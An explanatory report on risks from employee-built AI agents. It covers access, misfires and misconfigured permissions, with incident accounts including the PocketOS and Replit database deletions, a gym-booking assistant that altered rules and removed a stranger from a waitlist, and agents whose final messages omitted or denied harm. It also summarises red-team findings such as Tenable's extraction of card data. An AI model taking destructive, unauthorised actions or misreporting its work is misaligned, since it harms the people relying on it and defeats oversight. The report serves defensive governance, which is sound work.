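# Company rules for AI agents built by employees, and liability when those agents go wrong

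## What employee-built agents are and how they reach company systems

An AI agent is software in which a language model (a program that reads and produces text) chooses actions and other programs carry them out. An employee-built agent is one that an employee assembles outside the company's normal software development process, with or without approval. The builder is the employee who sets up the agent, chooses what it can do and gives it access. Builders don't need to be programmers, and many of the products they use require no code.

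Office workers have long made or acquired their own software, such as a spreadsheet macro that formats the month-end report or a subscription tool that a sales team adopts without telling the IT department. The latter practice is known as shadow IT. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, argue that agents will speed up shadow IT, because an employee who once had to find somebody else's tool can now make one at almost no cost. Unlike a macro, which repeats the steps its author wrote, an agent starts from a goal, and its model works out at least some of the steps on each run.

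When an employee-built agent pays the wrong supplier or emails a confidential file to a stranger, someone has to bear the loss, and the company has to decide what it will let staff build next. Who bears the loss and what the company allows both depend heavily on what the agent could reach and whose access rights it was using.

### The parts of an agent

There is no consensus on how to define an AI agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026), guidance from Singapore's technology regulator for companies deploying agents. Hannah Moran of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers a short, usable definition of agents as "models using tools in a loop" (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2025).

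A tool is a function the model can call to read or change something, for example to query a database, send an email or make a payment. The model only produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox by itself. Instead, the surrounding program gives it a list of tools, with a description of each and the inputs it takes. When the model's output names a tool and fills in the inputs, the program runs that tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model may then call another tool, and the loop continues until it produces a closing message instead. This sequence of calls is a tool chain, in which the model uses what one tool returns when it calls the next.

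A few more parts make this loop useful in an office. Instructions describe the model's job in ordinary language. Memory keeps information from one run to the next. A trigger, such as a user's message, a time of day or the arrival of an email, starts a run. Credentials (passwords, keys or login tokens) give the agent access to company systems.

Connectors are ready-made links between an agent and a system. One common kind follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that connects the agent to a system such as a mailbox and offers tools for using it, such as listing, reading and sending messages. The agent sends the server a structured request, and the server performs the operation and returns the result. Because one server often bundles several tools, a builder who installs it to read mail may also get the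 ability to send mail.

Some engineers use the word "agent" more narrowly. Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, whose essay Willison praises in *Building effective agents*, call a system a workflow if it takes models through steps fixed in advance, and an agent if the model directs its own steps and tool use. IMDA notes that most of what companies run falls between the two, with fixed rules for some steps and the model's discretion for others. For a company writing rules, the label matters less than the tools the system can use, so a workflow that can move money deserves more care than an agent that can only search the staff handbook.

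### One run of an accounts-payable agent

Take, as a running example, a finance analyst who is tired of matching invoices by hand. On a no-code platform the analyst builds an agent that reads a shared mailbox, matches invoices to purchase orders, edits supplier records, queues payments and emails suppliers. On an ordinary morning it might run like this:

1. A supplier's invoice arrives in the shared mailbox at 6:40. The arrival is the trigger. The platform starts a run and passes the model its instructions, the text of the email and the list of tools.
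2. The model calls the tool that opens attachments, which returns the invoice: 40 pumps at $120 each, $4,800 in all, with a purchase order number and a new contact address for the supplier's billing office.
3. It calls the purchasing database with that number. The order was for 40 pumps at $120, and the warehouse has logged the delivery, so everything agrees.
4. It looks up the supplier's record, which still has the old contact address, and overwrites it.
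5. It puts a payment of $4,800 in the queue for Thursday.
6. It emails the supplier with the payment date, and the run ends.

Some of an agent's tools only read information, such as those that open an attachment or look up an order. Others make changes, such as updating an address, queuing a payment or sending an email, which can't be reliably recalled. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, calls the first kind perception tools and the second kind action tools, and puts calculators, planners and similar tools in a third group, reasoning tools.

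Suppose the model confuses two suppliers with similar names. If it were a chatbot, the analyst would read a wrong sentence and might well notice the error before acting on it. An agent using the same model would carry the error straight into its next call, changing the wrong supplier's address and paying that supplier $4,800. The first person to notice may be the supplier who should have been paid. Stein argues that the underlying model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, and the tools determine whether that turns into harmful action.

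IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of things an agent can do, which depends on its tools and their permissions. Autonomy is how far it can decide for itself how to act, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The analyst could reduce the agent's action-space by removing the payment tool, or keep the tool and reduce the agent's autonomy by requiring a person to approve any payment above $1,000. Agents that operate a browser or a whole computer have the widest action-space, because they can do whatever a person could do at the same keyboard and need no specific tool for each system.

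### Whose access the agent uses

Every step in that run required a login. Whose login the agent used depends mostly on how the employee built it, and employees commonly build agents in one of four ways.

On no-code and low-code platforms, the builder assembles the agent from menus. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, for example, lets agents use two kinds of credentials. With end-user credentials, each person who uses the agent signs in, and the agent can do only what that person's account allows. With maker-provided credentials, the agent uses the builder's login no matter who is using it. Microsoft warns that a colleague might then retrieve information or perform actions that only the builder's account permits. Both options are available by default. Administrators can block maker-provided credentials with a switch that Microsoft scheduled for general release on 25 August 2026, according to a notice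 that itelio reposted.

When the switch blocks the builder's credentials, every tool call requires a live user to sign in, so agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail. This affects the accounts-payable agent, because nobody is there to sign in at 6:40 in the morning. To work unattended on this platform, the agent has to run on stored credentials, and the obvious ones are the analyst's own. But paying invoices is not low-risk, and Microsoft advises builders to use the author's credentials only where access is implicit or the use is low-risk, such as fetching a weather forecast.

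Agents built with little or no code can sometimes change data in company systems as well as read it. Microsoft says it sorts the tools its staff use to build agents by what the tools can produce. The simplest tools make agents that only answer from documents, and these need no review. Copilot Studio, which Microsoft classes as low-code or professional, can make agents that write to other systems through connectors. Staff can share some of these with up to ten people, but wider publication requires a review much like the one for professionally developed software.

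**Desktop and coding agents** run on the employee's own machine, with the rights of whoever is logged in. Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot's agent mode began as tools for programmers, but Canale and Soulis observe that they and general desktop agents are spreading to analysts, marketers and managers. These agents can also start local Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which Illinois Tech warns its users are programs running on their machines with their permissions. In practice, confirmation requests often limit what an agent can do. In the official MCP tutorial, for example, Claude Desktop needs the user's explicit permission for each action on their files. But users can turn such requests off, and Claude Code has a mode for this.

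An agent can be a script of only a few dozen lines that sends text to a model, reads the reply and runs the tool named in it. The script has the rights of the account it runs under, plus the access given by any keys the builder has pasted into it. If one of those keys belongs to an administrator's account, the agent in effect has an administrator's access.

**Consumer agents connected to work accounts.** An employee with a personal subscription to an AI assistant can link it to a work mailbox, calendar or file store. Stein explains that ChatGPT, for instance, can reach a Google Drive only after the user enables a Drive tool, gives a browser tool the login, or gives a code-running tool an access token. The assistant again uses the employee's own access, limited to what the employee granted. But the data goes to a service the employee signed up for, on terms the company may never have read.

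In all four, the easiest approach is to let the agent use the access of a person who already has it. The analyst has permission to edit supplier records and to queue payments because the job occasionally requires each. The agent holds both permissions all day, and the accounting system records its changes under the analyst's name.

That arrangement involves more people than the analyst. Colleagues in accounts payable also ask the agent whether an invoice has gone through or tell it to correct a record. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. There may be several vendors, since one firm can train the model, another run the platform and a third write the connector. The outsiders involved include suppliers waiting for payment, individuals whose bank details appear on invoices, and anyone who knows the address of the shared mailbox, because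 the agent will read what they send.

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad access. One of their cautionary examples is a procurement agent with access to financial systems, email and contracts, which is nearly the same as the agent the analyst has built.

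### How common they are

The most direct figures come from a September 2026 survey of more than 1,100 full-time workers by Clutch, which runs an online directory of business service providers (Tilo, 2026, *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds*). Of those workers, 64% had tried to build an agent, and 95% of those who tried had succeeded, or about six in ten workers overall. Among the builders, 91% said their agents had access to company data. Customer data was the most common kind, at 73%, followed by internal documents (51%), employee or HR information (49%) and financial records (33%). Nearly three-quarters said they knew exactly what data their agents could reach. Much of this activity is not secret, since 71% of employees said their employer encouraged them to build agents.

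Six in ten is probably too high for office workers in general. Tilo doesn't report how Clutch found its respondents or what counted as an agent in the questionnaire, and the uses people named suggest a loose definition. The most common was writing, editing or summarising, at 83%, while 20% named email drafting or inbox management. Many of these "agents" may be chatbots with saved instructions and a few uploaded files. By contrast, in a survey by the training company Section, 13% of workers reported building AI automations, and fewer than one in ten could say even roughly what an agent is. Clutch also has a commercial interest in the subject. Hannah Hicklen, the analyst who speaks for the 2026 survey, was the company's content marketing manager a year earlier, when *How Businesses are Embracing AI in the Workplace* (Hicklen, 2025) reported on a poll of 250 employees.

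The two surveys report different levels, and neither measures the trend. BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), which surveyed nearly 9,000 people, found that the integration of agents into workflows had more than doubled since 2025. The safest conclusion to draw from Clutch seems to be that company data usually goes into the agents employees build.

Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026, and used a language model to sort them into perception, reasoning and action tools. People who checked samples agreed with its sorting 81% of the time. Over those 16 months, action tools' share of total usage rose from 27% to 65%. Most of the rise came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a computer.

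"Usage" here is a rough measure based on downloads, which treats each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. Only 3,854 of the servers had download figures. The data also leaves out private company connectors and the pre-approved ones that users switch on inside a chatbot, which are the kinds a finance analyst would be most likely to use. Servers for software and IT work accounted for 90% of downloads, so the data mostly reflects what programmers install. The study is therefore good evidence that people who assemble agents increasingly give them tools that can change things, but weak evidence about finance departments.

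Finance still looks like a small part of agent use. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises an Anthropic study in which software engineering made up nearly half of agents' tool calls through Anthropic's public interface, and finance no more than a few percent. But the number of tools that let agents make payments is growing quickly. Stein counted 47 public MCP servers able to execute payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. Some of them handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer is especially hard to reverse.

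## Harmful actions by agents that no one attacked

An agent misfires when it takes a harmful or mistaken action with no attacker involved. Security research is mostly about attacks, but misfires account for most of the real harm in public reports. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collects reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026. An agent's action did real-world harm in 72 of them, and 62 of those involved no attacker. This proportion is rough, because reports over-represent the incidents people like to write about. By contrast, 88 of the 89 incidents that researchers staged on commercial products involved an attacker.

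### How misfires arise

The finance analyst's accounts-payable agent can go wrong in several ways without anyone trying to trick it.

An agent can misread what the user wants. For example, an analyst might tell an agent to clear old invoices out of a mailbox, meaning that it should file them, and the agent might delete them instead. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents, and identified 16,118 episodes where the programmer objected to something the agent had done. In 27% of these episodes, the agent had misread what the programmer wanted. Often the request had left something unspecified, and the agent made a plausible but wrong assumption.

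An agent can also treat a guess as a fact. For example, if an invoice arrives without a purchase order number, the agent might pick the order with the nearest amount and then proceed as if the supplier had given that number. Tang and colleagues attribute 11% of their episodes to premature action, where the agent acted before it had looked at enough of the project.

Shortcuts are harder to foresee. If the analyst asks for zero unmatched invoices by Friday, the agent could match each leftover invoice to any order that is still open. Engineers call this specification gaming because it satisfies the instruction as written but defeats its purpose.

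Loops can start with an ambiguous error message. For example, a payment tool might queue a $4,800 payment to a supplier but time out before confirming it. If the model treats the timeout as a failure and calls the tool again, the supplier gets paid twice.

Errors can also pass from one step to the next, as in the mix-up between two suppliers with similar names. Only the lookup is wrong, and every later step is correct for the record the lookup returned. Checking the payment against that record would not reveal the error.

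### How errors add up over a run

If an agent gets each step of a twelve-step run right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, roughly 11% of runs will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.114). An agent that handles 40 invoices a day, one per run, would get something wrong on four or five of them. The share of runs with an error rises to 46% if the agent is right 95% of the time at each step, and falls to about 1.2% if it is right 99.9% of the time.

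In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applies the same reasoning to long jobs. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord calls the evidence for this pattern "merely suggestive".

Errors are independent if an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. Without that assumption, the share of faulty runs can vary even if the error rate stays at 1% for every step. If all the errors fall in the same runs, for example because one supplier's unreadable scans spoil every step, only 1% of runs are faulty, but every step in those runs is wrong. If no run has more than one error, 12% of runs are faulty. The 11% figure for independent errors is therefore close to the maximum, and clustering produces fewer faulty runs with more errors in each.

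The true share can exceed 12% only if the 99% figure was too high. That is quite possible if the builder measured it on short, separate tests, because in the late steps of a real run the agent has much more text to read, some of it wrong.

Errors seem to cluster. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes self-conditioning, in which a model repeats the mistakes in its own earlier output. It estimates that something similar caused 20% to 48% of failures in three sets of agent tasks, depending on the set. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, runs tend to either finish fine or go catastrophically wrong, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

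However, an agent can make an error, fix it and still succeed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or failed beyond repair. Suppose, for illustration, that at each step a contaminated run has a 10% chance of failing for good and a 30% chance of having its error detected and corrected. Given enough steps, three quarters of contaminated runs recover (0.30 ÷ 0.40). If that second chance is only 5%, a third recover.

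Detecting errors is therefore very important, and agents are bad at it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a set of 2,518 recorded runs in which agents rarely caught their own errors. In the accounts-payable run, nothing checks the supplier's record after the agent overwrites it, and the money may be impossible to recover once Thursday's payment goes out.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one its customers rely on. The two fullest accounts come from interested parties. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails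 fix that* for Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database. The accounts agree on which command deleted the database but differ on some other points.

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the software for trying out changes. It ran into a mismatch in the login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage on Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required an API token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web domains. The agent sent Railway a single request containing the token, the volume's ID and the command `volumeDelete`. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. Crane says the whole thing took nine seconds.

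The deleted volume held the live database. Railway kept the backups in the same volume, so the deletion seemed to have erased them too. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data.

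Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, even for customers who have set up no backups of their own, and Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS got all its data back.

That rescue depended on how the agent had deleted the data. Another customer accidentally wiped a production database with a command run inside the database. In the support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, Railway replied that this was very different from losing a whole volume. An accounts-payable agent works inside a database, so its mistakes would resemble this customer's more than PocketOS's.

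#### What each party contributed

The model contributed by wrongly assuming the volume belonged only to staging, not checking, and looking for a token when it could have asked. Crane stresses that PocketOS was paying for the best model on the market. That probably gave less protection than Crane expected, because a more capable model isn't automatically more reliable, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues.

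PocketOS, as the builder, had left a long-lived token where the agent could read it, and had no recent backup outside Railway. In defence, Crane says Railway never warned that a token for managing domains could also delete a database, and complains that Railway's tokens can't be restricted. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. On either account, the token could do far more than managing domains required.

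Railway's share looks at least as large. It had designed its dashboard to keep a deleted volume for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind, but its API to delete the volume immediately, without confirmation. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume that another customer lost on 13 April, a Railway employee explains that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent, and quotes the documentation to that effect. After the PocketOS incident, Railway gave the API the same 48-hour delay. If that delay had already been in place, PocketOS could have undone the agent's mistake in a minute.

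Cursor, a fourth party, advertised guardrails against destructive commands in its documentation, but they didn't stop this one. Tom's Hardware had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic by the time Railway announced its changes.

Much of the press coverage dwelt on the agent's "confession", a list of the rules it had broken, which it produced when Crane asked for an explanation. The list is weak evidence of what went wrong. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the current conversation. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that the final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. A company that wants to know what its agent did needs the system's own records.

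### Replit, Amazon and a gym booking

In July 2025 a coding agent on the programming platform Replit deleted the live database of the company SaaStr. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 agent incidents and demonstrations, reports that the agent did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, and despite repeated instructions. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. The agent already had access to production, so it didn't have to search for a credential as the PocketOS agent did.

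Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident to test its reported cause, a database shared by development work and the live site. In their version, a user reports a broken search feature, and the project's automatic tests recreate a table in the live database each time they run. An agent that runs the tests to check its repair, as a careful programmer would, therefore wipes 1,206 records. Recent models did this in about half of the sessions. When the researchers pointed the tests at a temporary database and changed nothing else, the records survived in all 15 sessions. The commercial products Claude Code and Codex asked for permission and deleted nothing, but each was run only three times.

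The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage involving Amazon's coding agent Kiro made similar headlines but is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues couldn't get any model to repeat the Kiro deletion in a simulated cloud. They blame the public reports, which give the harmful command but little of what led up to it. Their test therefore doesn't show how much of the fault lay with the model and how much with the access it had.

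In the Australian gym case of August 2026, an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer, a stranger to the user, from a waiting list and couldn't reverse this, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). The Australian authorities treat the case as an example of specification gaming. The user got the booking and so had no particular reason to notice that anything was wrong.

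### How often agents misfire

In the Clutch survey of September 2026, 95% of employees reported problems with their agents. According to Tilo, 49% said an agent had sent something it shouldn't have, such as an email, and 42% said one had wrongly deleted or changed something. Inaccurate or misleading output was more common (70%), and 31% had seen an agent get stuck repeating the same action.

These figures are the closest to the subject of employee-built agents. They show that misfires are a common experience, but not how likely a given run is to go wrong, because they count people rather than runs. An agent that sends one bad email in a thousand counts the same as one that sends a bad email every morning.

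Tang and colleagues have better data on severity, at least for programming. Of the episodes in which a programmer objected, 90.5% led only to lost effort or trust, 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse, and 0.07%, or 11 cases, did damage that was hard to reverse. But a programmer was watching in these episodes, which may have limited the damage. Where the conversation shows how the problem ended, the agent fixed it after the programmer complained in 91% of cases and corrected itself unprompted in 3%. The accounts-payable agent starts work at 6:40 in the morning, when nobody is there to complain. The study also misses errors that programmers didn't notice or fixed without objecting.

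Controlled tests can count out-of-scope actions that users overlook. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding products harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder, and recorded actions outside the scope of the request. The three products that act freely by default overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product. *SNARE* (2026), a related benchmark, found unauthorised actions on about one in five harmless tasks.

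In *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), leading agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without a particular harmful side effect. One task required the agent to merge two files so that running the script again wouldn't duplicate text, and the agent did this by emptying one of the originals. The researchers deliberately kept tasks on which weaker agents had caused harm, so 37% is an unreliable estimate of how often agents avoid harm in ordinary work. The result does show that completing a task is poor evidence that the agent did it safely.

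Wang and colleagues come closest to testing causes across many incidents. In rebuilt versions of reported incidents, five models from four vendors repeated the harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, but in at most 1% once the researchers removed the hazard blamed in the incident report. Differences between incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between models explained 2%. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other models on the same incidents. Even so, a company probably gains more by changing what an agent can reach than by choosing a different model.

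None of these studies measures finance agents. For now, the analyst can get a trustworthy error rate for paying invoices only by counting errors in the agent's own runs.

### Why a written rule does not prevent deletion

Adding a line such as "never delete data" to an agent's instructions may not stop it from deleting data. PocketOS had written safety rules in its project, and the Replit user had repeatedly declared a freeze, but both agents deleted data anyway.

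Crane calls instructions of this kind "advisory, not enforcing". The model receives the rule as text, along with the emails, invoices and tool results, and the rule makes some outputs less likely. The program that runs the tools doesn't check the rule, even before a deletion.

Sometimes a rule doesn't cover what the agent does. The rule that the PocketOS agent quoted afterwards prohibited destructive git commands, which act on a project's code history, but the agent had deleted a storage volume through a web request. A person would apply the rule's reasoning to both, but a model may not. "Never delete supplier records" leaves a similar gap, because overwriting a supplier's bank details also destroys the old ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 207 incidents and exploits involving files and found that harmful writes (44%) were slightly more common than deletions (39%).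 Among cases where the reports made clear whether the owner could recover the data, 40% involved some permanent loss.

The rule can also go missing from the text the model reads. Long runs produce more text than a model can take in, so many agents periodically summarize the earlier part. Wang and colleagues describe an assistant, OpenClaw, whose user had told it to suggest deletions, not make them. The summary left out that instruction, and the assistant deleted more than 200 emails. *The Horizon Gap* explains that this is likely to recur because software that keeps whatever seems relevant to the task may drop a prohibition that hasn't yet come up.

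Perhaps more often, the rule is present but the model doesn't connect it with what it is about to do. Wang and colleagues examined 164 harmful sessions with two models. In 64 of them, the agent had already read something that revealed the hazard, but its own text never identified the hazard before it acted. In the Replit reconstruction, an agent sees running the tests as part of repairing a search feature, unrelated to the prohibition on changing the database.

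This would explain the results when the researchers tried different remedies on the incidents that each model repeated most often. With no remedy, harm occurred in 85% to 98% of sessions. Restating the rule in the user's message reduced this to 67% to 80%. Adding a note after each tool result that gave both the hazard and its consequence (these tests will drop the production database) cut harm to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other four models. But whoever writes such a note must already know about the hazard, and a builder who knew about it would presumably have moved the tests.

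Clear instructions can reduce harm. When Qu and colleagues explicitly stated what Claude Code was allowed to touch, it overstepped in none of the paired test scenarios, compared with 17.1% when they removed the statement. Such instructions take little effort to write, so the analyst should include them. They work best when the builder can list the boundaries beforehand, but the PocketOS agent went wrong using a file and a token that nobody had thought to mention.

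For data that the company must not lose, the restriction has to be enforced outside the model. If the agent's database tool uses a login without permission to delete data, a delete call returns an error, regardless of why the model made it.

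## Misconfigured permissions and tool connections

An agent is misconfigured when a person sets its permissions, logins, sharing or connections so that it can do more than its task needs. Builders often choose the permissions on an agent's login in a hurry or accept the default. A misconfiguration can go unnoticed for months because an agent with too much access does its ordinary work just as well as one with the right amount. The extra access causes harm when the model makes a mistake, as at PocketOS, or when someone uses the agent to get something they shouldn't have.

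Microsoft (2026) lists ten misconfigurations that it repeatedly sees in agents. In its example, a support team member connects a help desk agent to a company database so that it can look up customers, then turns off the login requirement because only colleagues will use it. That agent has more than half of the ten faults, and Microsoft says security teams rarely get an alert when someone creates one like it. Microsoft sells software that detects these faults, so it has a reason to stress them, but a builder can easily check for most of them without buying anything.

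### Too much access from the start

The most common shortcut is to give an agent every permission it might someday need. In the joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the examples of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings, not just the requester's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Any mistake the agent makes can then affect everything its permissions cover.

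The fix is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. The accounts-payable agent needs to read purchase orders and queue payments, but it doesn't need to change suppliers' bank details. The analyst could ask IT for a separate account without that permission and have the agent send any changes to those details to a colleague.

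As a test, the security company Tenable built an over-permissive travel-booking agent in Copilot Studio and loaded it with invented customers and card numbers. With a few simple prompts, Tenable got the card details and cut the price of a holiday to $0. A booking agent needs permission to create bookings, but not to set their prices.

Permission to edit agents can also be too broad. In July 2026, researchers created a rogue agent on Google's AI platform using a single edit permission. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* that one compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project. An agent that handles payments therefore shouldn't share a project with colleagues' experiments.

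### The builder's login and the confused deputy

Suppose the analyst shares the agent with the accounts-payable team, and it runs on the analyst's login. The analyst also records salaries in the accounts each month, so that login can open payroll. An intern on the team can see invoices but not payroll. The intern finds an unfamiliar name in an email, takes it for a contractor's, and asks the agent what the company paid this person in June. The agent searches the accounting system, finds a salary and reports it. The accounting system registers this as a permitted salary lookup by the analyst.

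This is the confused deputy problem, named in a 1988 paper by Hardy. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) cites that paper in its study of the same failure in agent software. In Hardy's example, a compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. The directory also held the billing file. A user without access to that file told the compiler to write some output there, and the compiler overwrote it.

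*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the problem by four conditions: the user lacks a permission, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the permission as a result. The intern's question meets all four, but so does a supplier's email asking when an invoice will be paid, since the supplier has no access to the accounts and the agent must read them to reply. Answering such questions is part of the agent's job, so the company can use the definition to find possible trouble but still has to decide what the agent may tell each person.

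*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses an example much like the intern's, and attributes the failure to the agent using its own permissions instead of the user's. The simplest fix is to have the agent use the credentials of whoever is asking, so that the payroll system rejects the intern's request. But then the agent can't work unattended or answer a warehouse colleague who has no access to the accounts. If the analyst needs it to do either, a better fix is to give the agent its own account, with access to invoices and payment dates but not payroll.

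Builders should check whose credentials each tool uses, because sources disagree about the default. Microsoft says in one post that Copilot Studio's tools use the end user's credentials by default and that builders get a warning if they change this, but also that certain tools default to the builder's credentials. Simon Maxwell-Stewart of the security company BeyondTrust says in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* that the platform defaults to the builder's credentials. Microsoft has also developed a check to stop people sharing agents that rely on the builder's credentials. It scheduled the public preview for 24 July 2026, according to a notice that itelio reposted.

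One agent can also become another's confused deputy, using its own permissions to do something the other agent isn't allowed to do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that models are especially prone to this because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever instructs them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user allows one agent only to summarise invoices. That agent reads a payment request in an email and passes it to a finance agent without mentioning that its own permission was read-only. The finance agent has a valid login, so the payment goes through.

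### Keys that never expire

A static key is a password that software uses, and it works until someone cancels it. Builders often paste one into an agent while testing and forget to take it out. Anyone who can open the agent's settings may then be able to read the key and use it elsewhere. If several agents share a key, the company can't cancel it for one without cutting off the rest, and its records may not show which agent did what.

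*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead collected settings from across the whole computer and exposed live passwords.

To fix this, the company should give each agent its own key and keep it in a vault, a service that supplies the key when the agent runs. Where possible, the company should use credentials that expire when the job is done. Many systems support OAuth, a standard that lets a user sign in and approve specific access for a program. The program then receives a token instead of the user's password.

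A breach at Composio (2026), which supplies connectors for agents, shows why the kind of credential matters. In May 2026 an attacker got into an internal agent that monitored Composio's systems, and then reached customers' credentials. The breach leaked 5,001 connections for GitHub, where programmers store code, and probably gave the attacker access to a cache of 5,241 Composio keys. Composio deleted every customer key created before 11 p.m. on 22 May, which broke the service for anyone who hadn't replaced theirs. It also cancelled OAuth tokens for roughly 100 connected services. But it couldn't cancel most of the static keys that customers had stored for other companies' services, so it told customers to replace them at each provider.

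### Permissions checked only once

Some systems check an agent's permissions when it starts and store the result, which is called caching. Suppose the analyst moves to another team on Monday and IT withdraws the right to queue payments. If the agent's session began on Friday and the payment system relies on Friday's check, the agent can keep queuing payments until the session ends.

The simplest fix is to have the payment system recheck permissions at every call. If it can't do that, shorter sessions make withdrawn permissions expire sooner. With a one-hour session, a permission that IT withdraws at nine is gone by ten.

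### Connectors nobody has vetted

A builder who installs somebody else's connector trusts its author with whatever the agent can reach. In April 2026, this kind of trust led to a breach at Vercel, a cloud hosting company. According to Field Effect, an employee had independently used a work account to sign up for an AI office suite from a small firm, Context.ai, and had approved "Allow All" permissions. An attacker who had compromised Context.ai appears to have used a stolen OAuth token to get into the employee's Google account. Paganini (2026) reports in *Third-party AI hack triggers Vercel breach, internal environments accessed* that the attacker then reached some of Vercel's internal systems and a limited amount of customer data.

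Vercel brought in Google's Mandiant team and other security firms. It said the compromise of the AI tool might affect hundreds of users across many organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026). Context.ai stressed that Vercel wasn't an enterprise customer and that Context.ai's enterprise product was unaffected. That distinction didn't help Vercel much, because one of its employees had connected the consumer product to a company account.

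Connectors for well-known products can also be insecure. Akamai found vulnerabilities in MCP servers for three database products, Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba's RDS. The problems included missing authentication, and the Pinot flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0.

To correct this, the company can keep a list of approved connectors and block all others from work accounts. Builders also need to check what each approved connector can do. Microsoft warns that MCP tools may be on by default, carry over when someone copies an agent, or stay active after they are no longer needed.

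Limits on a connection can still help after attackers steal a vendor's tokens. In 2025 attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, a sales application that the identity company Okta used. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* says the attackers tried those tokens on Okta's customer database and failed because of controls already in place. Okta sells such controls, but the example shows that a stolen token may not work.

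### How two safe connectors can leak data

An agent with one connector that reads supplier records and another that sends email can send a supplier's bank details to a stranger. It might do this by mistake, for example by attaching the wrong record to a reply. Each connector could pass a security review on its own, because neither can both read the records and send them.

The number of possible leaks grows quickly, because any source can feed any outlet. The accounts-payable agent reads three sources (the mailbox, the purchasing database and the supplier records) and has one outlet, email, so there are three routes out. If the analyst adds a shared file store and a chat channel, there are four sources and two outlets, or eight routes. A reviewer who looked only at the two new connectors before approving them would have allowed five new routes.

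Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, make the general point that individually authorised steps can add up to an outcome nobody approved. *DelegateGuard* (2026) cites research in which data leaked between agents even with access control in place. Ordinary access control checks whether the agent may read a record and whether it may send an email, but usually nothing checks whether that record may go in that email.

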